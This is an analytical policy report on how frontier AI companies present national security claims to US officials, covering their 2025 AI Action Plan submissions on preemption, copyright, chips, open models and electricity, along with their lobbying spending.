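# How Frontier AI Developers Use National Security Briefings to Seek Favorable Policy

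## How AI developers' security claims reach government

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train some of the most capable AI models. They regularly tell governments what those models mean for national security, often while asking for something. On May 8, 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that American models were still the "best models in the world" and that it was very hard to say how far ahead of China they were, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He also stressed at the hearing that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported.

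In this report, a national security briefing is any communication, public or private, in which a developer tells officials what AI means for national security. Altman's testimony had the usual parts. His remark about the best models was a capability claim, a statement about what a developer's own models can do now or will soon do. His remark about China was a claim about a rival, which covers how capable foreign developers are, how fast they are advancing or how they gained their capabilities. His plea about regulation was a policy request, a statement of what the developer wants the government to do.

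Capability claims, claims about rivals and policy requests need different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about its capabilities. Checking a claim about a rival requires testing the rival's model or gathering intelligence about its chips and staff, and an American company may know little more about these than a well-read outsider. A policy request is a proposal, and people can reject it even if they accept every fact presented with it.

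Altman cited competition with China to ask for less government intervention, but Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited it to ask for more, in the form of export controls (government limits on selling or sending goods or technology abroad). In December 2025 Chhabra gave a Senate subcommittee a *Statement for the Record* (2025) on China's challenge to American AI. Anthropic had recently concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind an espionage campaign that used its model. Chhabra's first recommendation was "stringent controls on AI Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

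Nearly all the public evidence on such briefings comes from the United States.

### The channels and who can check them

Public comments are the most open channel. In February 2025 the White House's science office asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, the national strategy that the administration published that July. The government's page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, holds 10,068 replies. Officials removed proprietary material before posting them, so a reader may not see everything a company sent. Outsiders could still dispute the claims that were published. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a technology newsletter's column on the companies' submissions, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its developers had to pay to license data.

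Members of Congress can question witnesses directly when they testify. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that the US could win the race to build "powerful AI", but that winning would not be enough without safety (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Members followed up in writing, and Clark's *Questions for the Record* (2025) are also public. In the first question, Representative Seth Moulton asked which international norms should govern military AI, which was reasonable but did not test Clark's account of the race. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but the threat of prosecution does little to make witnesses more careful about forecasts or opinions on how far behind China is.

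A letter to a member of Congress becomes public only if the sender or the recipient releases it. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, does not cover Congress.

Closed meetings leave outsiders much less to check, because they learn what a company said only if someone present tells them, and the law may forbid that if the meeting was classified. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported on January 19 that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on January 30. Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) appeared on January 31, with a photograph credited to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes further closed meetings between the White House and companies in 2026, some about security concerns raised by Anthropic's Mythos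 model.

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives the government access to a model as well as claims about it. The main government body for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Because government staff can run the model themselves, testing is the best check officials have on a capability claim. The public benefits from this check only when CAISI publishes its findings.

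In August 2026 the White House went ahead with another voluntary arrangement. Developers would give the government early access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and agencies would measure those models against a classified benchmark, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Semafor reported that the government was asking for access to the most powerful models 30 days before release.

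### Why officials depend on the developers

Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Officials can learn about foreign competitors from intelligence agencies, and some Chinese models are free to download, but they have far fewer ways to find out what an American company will release in six months. The developer decides which results to show them and when, and can give a misleading picture without saying anything false.

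OpenAI's Astra is a recent example. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the model "a significant step forward" in early September 2026. OpenAI had not yet released the model and had itself rated it "critical". Government review was voluntary.

Access alone is not enough for officials to check a developer's results, because the tests are immature. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that the science of AI security and safety was "still nascent", with many open questions about how best to evaluate advanced models. Officials may therefore need the developer's help to design the tests.

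Private briefings make this dependence worse. Suppose a company privately tells officials that its next model can break into well-defended networks, that a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, and that a national rule should therefore replace state AI laws. A competitor with a similar model might dispute the first claim, an academic who has tested the Chinese laboratory's models might dispute the second, and a state legislator would surely want to respond to the conclusion. But none of them knows the company made these claims, so officials hear no reply unless they seek one.

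Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks would help attackers, and a published benchmark is easier to game. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark for the new White House reviews but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Yet the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to three sources in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' worries that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. A columnist at Semafor thought there was less to hide than people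 feared, because the government had not yet worked out how to judge these models. If that is right, officials rely on the companies even more than the secrecy suggests.

### DeepSeek R1 and the race narrative

On January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a model of the same kind released in full the month before, on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. DeepSeek let anyone download R1. It had also said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

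DeepSeek's model alarmed Washington because US policymakers had assumed a comfortable lead over China in AI. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly to hold back Chinese AI, yet the model seemed to be months behind the best American ones and cheap to train. Some people concluded that the controls had failed. Others replied that DeepSeek had trained on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023, so the controls had barely begun to work.

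Developers soon cited R1 in their requests. Platformer found that OpenAI and Meta invoked DeepSeek in March 2025 to justify policies they had wanted before the company was widely known, while Anthropic used it to argue for more government testing. Altman's closed briefing of January 30 had also been scheduled before R1 came out. The timing suggests that R1 gave companies another argument for policies they already wanted, though it does not show whether that argument was sound.

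R1 fitted easily into the race narrative, the belief that states are competing for a decisive lead in AI and so slowing down means losing to a rival. The US government has held some version of this belief. The White House that issued the 2025 Action Plan saw AI innovation as a race, primarily with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Senate committee that heard Altman had already titled its hearing "Winning the AI Race." People outside the AI companies say similar things. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a policy institute, told a House committee in a *Written Statement* (2026), "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher."

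Amplification happens when a developer's communication makes officials believe the race narrative or act on it more strongly than they otherwise would. If an official already believed in the race and would have acted the same way without the briefing, the case is not evidence of amplification, however often the developer used the word "race".

### What companies spend on lobbying

Federal disclosure filings record part of the companies' effort to influence policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Since the start of 2024 the three have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

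Nvidia accounts for a lot of this, and it is mainly a chip maker. POGO's percentages imply a total of about $6.1 million for the second quarter, of which Anthropic and OpenAI spent only a little over half. Both started from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Those figures had grown a good deal by 2026, as the same article and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) show, but Meta and Google, which also train large models, still spent more:

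| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any Big Tech company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Much of that money has nothing to do with national security, since Meta also lobbies on privacy and children's safety online. Some of Anthropic's spending may have been defensive, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline. The totals therefore don't measure how much security briefing goes on.

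The filings also give few details about lobbying. A company reports its quarterly spending, the issues it lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies it contacted. Anthropic's second-quarter disclosures, for instance, covered export controls and cybersecurity and listed contacts with the White House, Commerce and Treasury. A company does not have to disclose the dates of meetings, the names of the officials or what its lobbyists told them. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count committee testimony or comments responding to a public notice in the Federal Register as lobbying contacts. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist.

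Money spent on state politics and elections is also missing, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. That is nearly five times what the three companies in POGO's analysis spent on federal lobbying in almost three years, though the two groups of spenders only partly overlap. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter campaign finance laws and describes the donors as a single bloc. POGO notes that companies differ on regulation and that some favor more oversight.

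### Four questions to ask of a briefing

A security claim can serve a developer's interests and still be true. Anthropic stands to gain if chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but Chinese state hackers may still have used its model exactly as the company described. The company's interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, especially since interested parties have exaggerated security threats before.

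Growing AI capability can support a request for either more or less regulation, so a developer's security claim needs further argument to show that the requested policy follows from it. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that AI could do great harm and proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. Two years later, when models were more capable and Chinese competition was closer, he and three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The threat from China may have grown enough to justify the change.

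Agreement between a company's request and a later policy is weak evidence that a briefing changed the policy. When the White House invited comments on the Action Plan, it had already said that it wanted to sustain American "dominance" in AI and avoid burdensome rules, so a company could have read the invitation and asked for what was coming anyway. Better evidence would be a change in policy direction soon after a briefing, or an unusual detail that appeared first in a company's request and then in the policy.

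The last question, whether the briefing strengthened the race narrative, is the hardest to answer because officials also heard about the race from colleagues, think tanks and the news. A briefing can strengthen that narrative without changing policy. A company may fail to get the permit or subsidy it asked for and still leave officials more convinced that the country must not slow down.

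## What developers told the White House in March 2025

The comments on the AI Action Plan let outsiders read a developer's security claims and its requests in the same document. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's fifteen-page submission on March 13. Anthropic (2025) had sent its ten pages a week earlier. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated March 13. Microsoft made its main complaint in a February 27 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) summarized its other requests. Meta gave its submission to Platformer, which quoted from it.

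Communication with the White House went beyond these documents. Lehane said the administration had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed discussions of AI strategy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

If a company's submission repeats a request it made before DeepSeek released R1, R1 was not the original reason for that request. If a security claim supports a request only with additional assumptions, those assumptions need their own evidence. If two companies cite R1 to support opposite requests, its release alone can't settle which policy is right.

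### What the companies said about R1

OpenAI and Anthropic both played down R1 itself. Lehane wrote that its reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" but that it mattered as a gauge of the competition. He concluded from this that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". A Chinese model on par with several American ones is decent evidence that the lead was not wide, but showing that it was narrowing would require measurements of the gap at two dates, which Lehane did not give.

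He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. He cited a Cisco blog post for his claim that DeepSeek's users gave up their privacy and security, but gave no source for his claims of state subsidy and control.

Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". It worried that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when they were clearly malicious. A model can answer every such question without telling an attacker anything useful, so this result measures compliance rather than capability. Anthropic did not say how many questions it had asked, or whether American models that anyone can download would have refused them.

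Google did not mention DeepSeek. It wrote that America's lead was "not assured" and brought up China only in a passage on patents. It still asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, including relief from state laws and access to training data, so a company could argue for these policies without citing DeepSeek's R1 model.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told GZERO Media (2025) that invoking Chinese models was a "competitive play" by OpenAI, which felt threatened by DeepSeek and other open models. That may well be true, but OpenAI's argument could still be right.

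| Company | Argument about China | Position on exports | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R1 shows that the American lead is small | Let more countries buy American chips without caps | Relief from state laws, fair use, public finance, faster permits |
| Anthropic | R1 answers dangerous questions, and future models will be more capable | Tighten limits on chips and on some models | Government testing, 50 gigawatts of power, links to intelligence agencies |
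| Google | Foreign patent holders, some of them Chinese, could block American AI | Reduce the burden on American cloud companies | Relief from state laws, fair use, limits on developers' liability |
| Microsoft | Caps on chips would push friendly countries toward China | Drop the caps and keep the security standards | Faster permits, a stronger grid, access to data |
| Meta | DeepSeek could set the world's standard | No export controls on open models | Fair use by executive order |

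### Requests older than R1

OpenAI had published most of its program a week before R1 came out. Its Economic Blueprint of January 13, *AI in America* (2025), called AI "a race America can and must win" and did not mention DeepSeek. Lehane told the White House that the March proposals derived from the Blueprint or, for copyright, updated it.

| Subject | Blueprint, January 13 | Submission, March 13 |
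|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Preemption for companies that join voluntary federal testing | The same exchange, with wider liability protections |
| Training data | Freedom to learn from publicly available information | Fair use of copyrighted work, as a matter of national security |
| Finance | Government purchase commitments and help with credit | Purchase commitments, guarantees, tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund |
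| Permits | Special economic zones with faster permits | The same zones, with a possible national security waiver from environmental review |
| Power equipment | No request | Priority orders for turbines and transformers |

OpenAI's tone changed more than its list of requests did. In January it complained of a "patchwork" of state rules but also praised the states as "laboratories for democracy" with a vital role in spreading AI's benefits. In March Lehane listed the states' laws among China's strategic advantages.

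Meta's main request was even older. Meta (2024) argued in a March 2024 filing to a Commerce Department agency that open models lead to better and safer products. It also said that restricting them would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*. By November 2024, Meta was arguing in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that American open models had to beat Chinese ones.

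Anthropic's request for government testing also predates R1. The company asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on agreements that it and OpenAI had signed in August 2024.

The requests may still be good ones. A company that had warned of Chinese competition in 2024 could fairly point to R1 as a sign that it had been right. But how much R1 adds to the case has to be assessed separately for each request.

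### Information in exchange for preemption

In OpenAI's first proposal, Lehane suggested that developers could volunteer to work with a federal office under the Commerce Department, perhaps a reimagined AI Safety Institute. The government would learn about new capabilities and risks and test models on secure premises. In return, participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and federal preemption, meaning that national law would override state rules on the security of frontier models.

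There is a reasonable case for this. Federal agencies know far more about nuclear weapons and foreign hackers than state legislatures do, and some of what they know is classified. A frontier model is also the same product in every state, so fifty sets of safety tests would duplicate a lot of work. Google similarly called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative", though it did not offer information in exchange.

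The size of the problem is harder to judge. Lehane wrote that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, but many bills never pass, and AI bills cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and hiring. The preemption he described would apply only to rules on frontier model security. His only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

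The government's gain is also unclear. OpenAI had already agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to its major models, and Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most top AI firms had volunteered for much the same arrangement under President Biden. Officials would therefore be offering protection in exchange for access they largely had. The program would also be "purely voluntary", and Lehane did not say what a company must disclose to qualify for protection or whether it would lose that protection by withholding information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Star Spangled AI*, its response to the January version, that OpenAI conceded very little and wanted total preemption of state safety rules in return. "Total" is an overstatement, since the Blueprint limited preemption to risks that federal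 security agencies would handle.

Even if the American lead was small, that would justify states standing aside only if their laws slowed American developers by a meaningful amount, Chinese developers escaped the same burden, and voluntary federal testing dealt with the dangers the states were worried about. Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies, which is surely true when a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download. He did not estimate how much any state law would slow OpenAI.

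He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could support the trade but not deliver it alone. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, went further than OpenAI. It asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed, according to Axios. Anthropic did not ask for preemption.

### The copyright argument

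Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for training models on their work without permission, and the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft when the submissions went in. The developers rely on fair use, a doctrine of American law that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Lehane gave a legal argument for this: training extracts patterns from works to make something new and does not replace the originals. He then added a security argument, which has five steps:

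1. Developers need a very wide range of data, including copyrighted work, to build the best models.
2. Chinese developers will use that data whatever American courts decide.
3. Without fair use, American developers will lose access to it.
4. Losing access means losing the AI race.
5. Losing the race would do more harm than fair use does to authors and publishers.

More data has generally made models better. But Lehane's own submission suggests that data had become somewhat less decisive, because OpenAI had found it could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

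The claim about Chinese developers is plausible, although Lehane offered no evidence for it beyond saying there was "little doubt". An American novelist would struggle to enforce a copyright against a laboratory in Hangzhou. Lehane also wrote that China probably already has "access to all the same data". If so, China would gain a data advantage only if American developers lost some of their access.

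The weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers would lose access to books and newspapers if a court rejected fair use. They could still use these works with permission, and OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with several large publishers. In a letter to the White House quoted by Platformer, more than 400 actors, musicians and other Hollywood figures also argued that companies could negotiate licenses "just as every other industry does".

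But licensing everything would be hard. A large training set contains work by millions of people, many of them impossible to find, and a start-up has less money to pay them than Google does. Google complained of "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". A ruling against fair use could be very expensive for American developers, and some data might be out of reach in practice. This argument is serious but weaker than Lehane's, in which American companies have no access.

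Lehane also overstated the risk when he wrote that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". In January OpenAI had named four keys to winning on AI: chips, data, energy and talent. Lehane told Fox Business that America was ahead on chips and talent, and a country that leads on two of the four would not obviously lose because data became more expensive. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed ties to the New York Times and, through a partner, to Anthropic, had called Lehane's claim absurd.

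Neither side seriously weighed the harms against each other. The Hollywood letter warned that weaker copyright would threaten 2.3 million jobs and more than $229 billion in annual wages, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. Those figures appear to be totals for the whole arts and entertainment industry, not estimates of what it would lose.

One can also support fair use without claiming that the race would otherwise be over. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, argued in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that precedent and sound policy both favor fair use for training, and that the government must be ready to act if courts disagree.

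OpenAI's request was milder than its warning. Lehane asked the government to watch the lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk", press other countries not to impose stricter rules on American companies, and release more government data. Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. A president can't rewrite copyright law by executive order, so the courts would still have had to decide whether it was.

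Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument again in August 2026, writing that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones on training data and that policy should change, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported.

### Power and money

OpenAI wanted the government to help pay for data centers. Lehane supported tax credits, loans, guarantees and purchase commitments, under which agencies promise in advance to buy computing power. He warned that "hundreds of billions of dollars" in global funds were waiting to be invested in AI projects and would flow to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America moved too slowly. The January Blueprint had put the sum at $175 billion.

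If investors have that much money ready, it is not obvious why taxpayers should share the risk. OpenAI argued in the Blueprint that private markets alone might not pay for all the infrastructure AI needs. Lehane added that newcomers struggle to raise capital when competing with established cloud companies. This could be right, but it is an argument about how well capital markets work, and R1 doesn't support it. If anything, R1 is evidence against it, because it is a strong model that DeepSeek said it had trained cheaply.

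Lehane also told the White House that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it. By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount, or one step. A country that spends ten times as much as its rival is one step ahead, and doubling its spending from there would add only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). Public finance would therefore widen a lead slowly. OpenAI would reply that small gains matter a great deal, as Lehane wrote that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He gave no evidence for this claim, and the case for large subsidies depends heavily on it.

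Two of the requests for faster construction were new in March. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve or fund. Lehane suggested exclusions from the act inside special AI zones, "such as a national security waiver". This would help where federal review delays a project. But Lehane also described several other causes of delay, including state and local approvals and disputes over which customers should pay for a new power line.

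He also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets it move certain orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The priority would cover gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and other power equipment for data centers. In the short run, such an order changes who waits for a turbine without increasing the number built, so the request depends on the premise that a data center matters more to national defense than whatever the displaced customer would have powered.

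Anthropic made the boldest request for electricity, a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, or about a tenth of the average load on the American grid. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The target would be enough for ten such training runs at once, with nothing left for serving customers. Anthropic said the country would need to multiply its five-gigawatt projection across all the leading developers, but it didn't show how it calculated the target. For comparison, Google cited a projection that AI data centers would add nearly 40 gigawatts of demand worldwide between 2024 and 2026.

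Anthropic argued on security grounds that an electricity shortage might force American developers to build abroad, where authoritarian governments were already offering cheap energy and could steal or seize their models. The companies control part of that risk, since they choose where to keep their models. The government could also forbid them to move the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic's submission asked for export restrictions on some models. But a ban would not supply the missing electricity, so the basic case for building more power in America still holds.

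OpenAI also wanted the government as a customer. Lehane complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and proposed a faster path for AI tools. His criteria included American incorporation and a company's own model ranking in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily have met both, and the second would have excluded contractors that resell someone else's model.

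### Testing and intelligence

Anthropic based its security requests on a forecast. It defined "powerful AI" as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, and can work on their own for days or weeks. Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the document's opening page, the company was more certain, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

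Anthropic supported the forecast by saying that its own model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It said that exercises with the American and British government institutes had validated this. The footnote for those exercises cites the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

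Anthropic used these claims and its test of R1 to argue that the government should be able to assess any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic. It asked for specialist staff, secure computers and a set of national security tests. The request follows fairly directly from the claims, because if a capable model that answers dangerous questions might appear on the internet at any time, officials need a way to find out what it can do. Good tests would also be useful if Anthropic's forecast is wrong, because they would show that.

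Testing has clearer limits for foreign models than for American ones. Officials could learn that a Chinese model was dangerous only once they had it, and by then anyone might have downloaded it. For American developers, Anthropic went further and wrote that they should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks. This requirement would burden Anthropic too, though perhaps less than it would burden competitors that had done less testing.

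Anthropic also wanted classified and unclassified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, based on the system that banks and utilities already use to share warnings about attacks. This makes sense as a defense against theft, because intelligence agencies may see an attack coming before a company does. Whoever steals a frontier model gets the benefit of all the chips used to train it, even if export controls bar them from buying those chips.

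The same list of requests, however, included "systematic collaboration" between companies and agencies to monitor foreign rivals' abilities. Companies that want tighter controls on Chinese developers would then be helping the government judge how dangerous those developers are, where outsiders couldn't respond. Anthropic also asked the agencies to make foreign AI a top priority for their own intelligence collection, which should make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. Whether officials relied more or less on companies overall would depend largely on which grew faster, the collaboration or the agencies' own collection.

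After the administration published the Action Plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but still called for stricter export controls.

### Chips for China and for everyone else

In its most technical request, Anthropic asked the government to close what it considered a loophole in the American limits on chip sales to China. The loophole was the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within those limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but it has a lot of memory and is very good at generating text. This helps in training reasoning models such as R1, because developers train them partly by having them write many attempted solutions and rewarding the ones that work.

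This request follows closely from a specific claim that any chip engineer could check, but it also depends on the assumption that Chinese developers could not soon get something nearly as good from a Chinese manufacturer. Anthropic also wrote that earlier controls had "effectively constrained" America's competitors from making significant advances, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm over R1 unless DeepSeek would otherwise have done much better.

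The companies disagreed most openly over chip sales to the rest of the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 close allies could buy American AI chips freely, most countries could buy a capped amount, and China and a few others could not buy any.

Anthropic thought the rules for middle-tier countries were too loose. A buyer there could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license, and the order did not count against the country's cap. Ten such buyers could bring in 17,000 chips without review, and some of them might end up in China. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold but left the number to the government committee that reviews such sales.

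Microsoft thought the same tier was too strict. It argued that customers in Poland, India or Singapore could no longer be sure of getting the computing power they would need and would look elsewhere, making the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". It wanted the government to drop the caps but keep the rule's security standards for data centers. Google objected to "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Lehane took a middle position, proposing to keep the three tiers but move most countries into the top one if they committed to democratic principles for AI.

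These positions fit the companies' businesses well. Microsoft and Google rent out computing power around the world, and Anthropic mainly sells access to its models. But the companies also disagreed about facts. Microsoft assumed that a country denied American chips would buy Chinese ones, and Anthropic assumed that some countries with easy access would let chips leak to China. Both could be true of different countries. Officials could not settle either claim from R1, but they could investigate both by looking at how many chips Chinese manufacturers had to sell abroad and how many American ones smugglers were moving.

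### Open models

DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Meta had released its Llama models in the same way, and it took R1 as proof that America must not restrict the practice. In the submission that Platformer quoted, Meta wrote that export controls on open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard the world builds on, and would spread authoritarian values along with the technology.

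Anthropic's concern about the same release was that the model answered most questions about biological weapons and that nobody could recall it. It asked for tests of models on the open internet and for export restrictions on "certain model weights". It did not say whether those should include weights that a developer wants to publish, so Anthropic and Meta were not completely opposed. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights exempted published ones. Meta was therefore arguing against a restriction that did not yet exist.

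Three groups with less at stake than Meta also wanted America to stay at the frontier of open models, according to Just Security's comparison of the submissions. They were the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and two security think tanks. Like Meta, they worried that developing countries would otherwise adopt Chinese models with authoritarian values built in.

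The main objection to open American models is that China can use them too. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts a November 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some connected to the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report to support a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open models. Platformer pointed out that Meta's submission omitted this episode.

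R1 is a better reply to this objection than Meta's own argument about standards. If the Chinese military can already download a Chinese model as good as Llama, withholding Llama denies it very little. The reply works only while the two countries' open models are about equally good. An American model far ahead of anything from China would give the Chinese military something it couldn't already get, so Meta's case for releasing a model weakens as that model's lead over its Chinese rivals grows.

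## Requests for electricity, finance and computing power

Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, started a House working group on AI and energy in February 2025 and asked for outside ideas the next month. Chan Park, who heads OpenAI's policy work in the US and Canada, replied that "infrastructure is destiny", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group*. Park wanted more gas, nuclear, renewable and geothermal power, quicker permits for transmission lines, and more federal investment in the supply of AI hardware. Part of Park's security argument was that key technologies for packaging chips, the step that turns them into usable parts, were heavily concentrated in Taiwan.

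That is a fair reason to make some of these parts in America, but not to build power plants, which Park justified by the broader need to outpace China. OpenAI would gain from both, since it needs huge amounts of chips and electricity. Anthropic and Microsoft had also asked for help with power in March, but unlike OpenAI, neither had made public finance a main request.

Nextgov/FCW quoted no figures from Park's letter. OpenAI put numbers on the argument that autumn.

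### The "electron gap"

In a letter dated October 27, Lehane (2025) told Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the US only 51. He called the difference an "electron gap", said limits on electricity threatened America's advantage in AI, and asked for a national target of 100 new gigawatts a year. OpenAI repeated the Chinese figure in another submission to the White House, this time to argue for more computing power for scientists.

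The Chinese figure is right. Solar capacity grew by 277 gigawatts that year, according to Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*, which used official Chinese data. Climate Energy Finance's *Monthly China Energy Update* (2025) gives 79 gigawatts of new wind power, 54 of thermal power (mostly coal), 14 of hydropower and 4 of nuclear. With solar, these come to about 429 gigawatts. Renewables Now reported an official American figure of 48.6 gigawatts, which is close to Lehane's 51.

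Lehane made one mistake with the numbers. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". But 51 GW can't be 12% of a world total that includes China's 429 GW. It is 12% of the Chinese figure, as OpenAI said in a blog post. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had given 12% as the American share of global growth, so the letter probably mixed up two statistics.

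The gap between China and the US grew in 2025. China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The US added 53 gigawatts, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), from the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.

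| Gigawatts added | China, 2024 | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 315 | 27 |
| Wind | 79 | 119 | under 6 |
| Batteries | left out | left out | 15 |
| Everything else | 72 | 109 | about 5 or more |
| Total | 429 | 543 | 53 |

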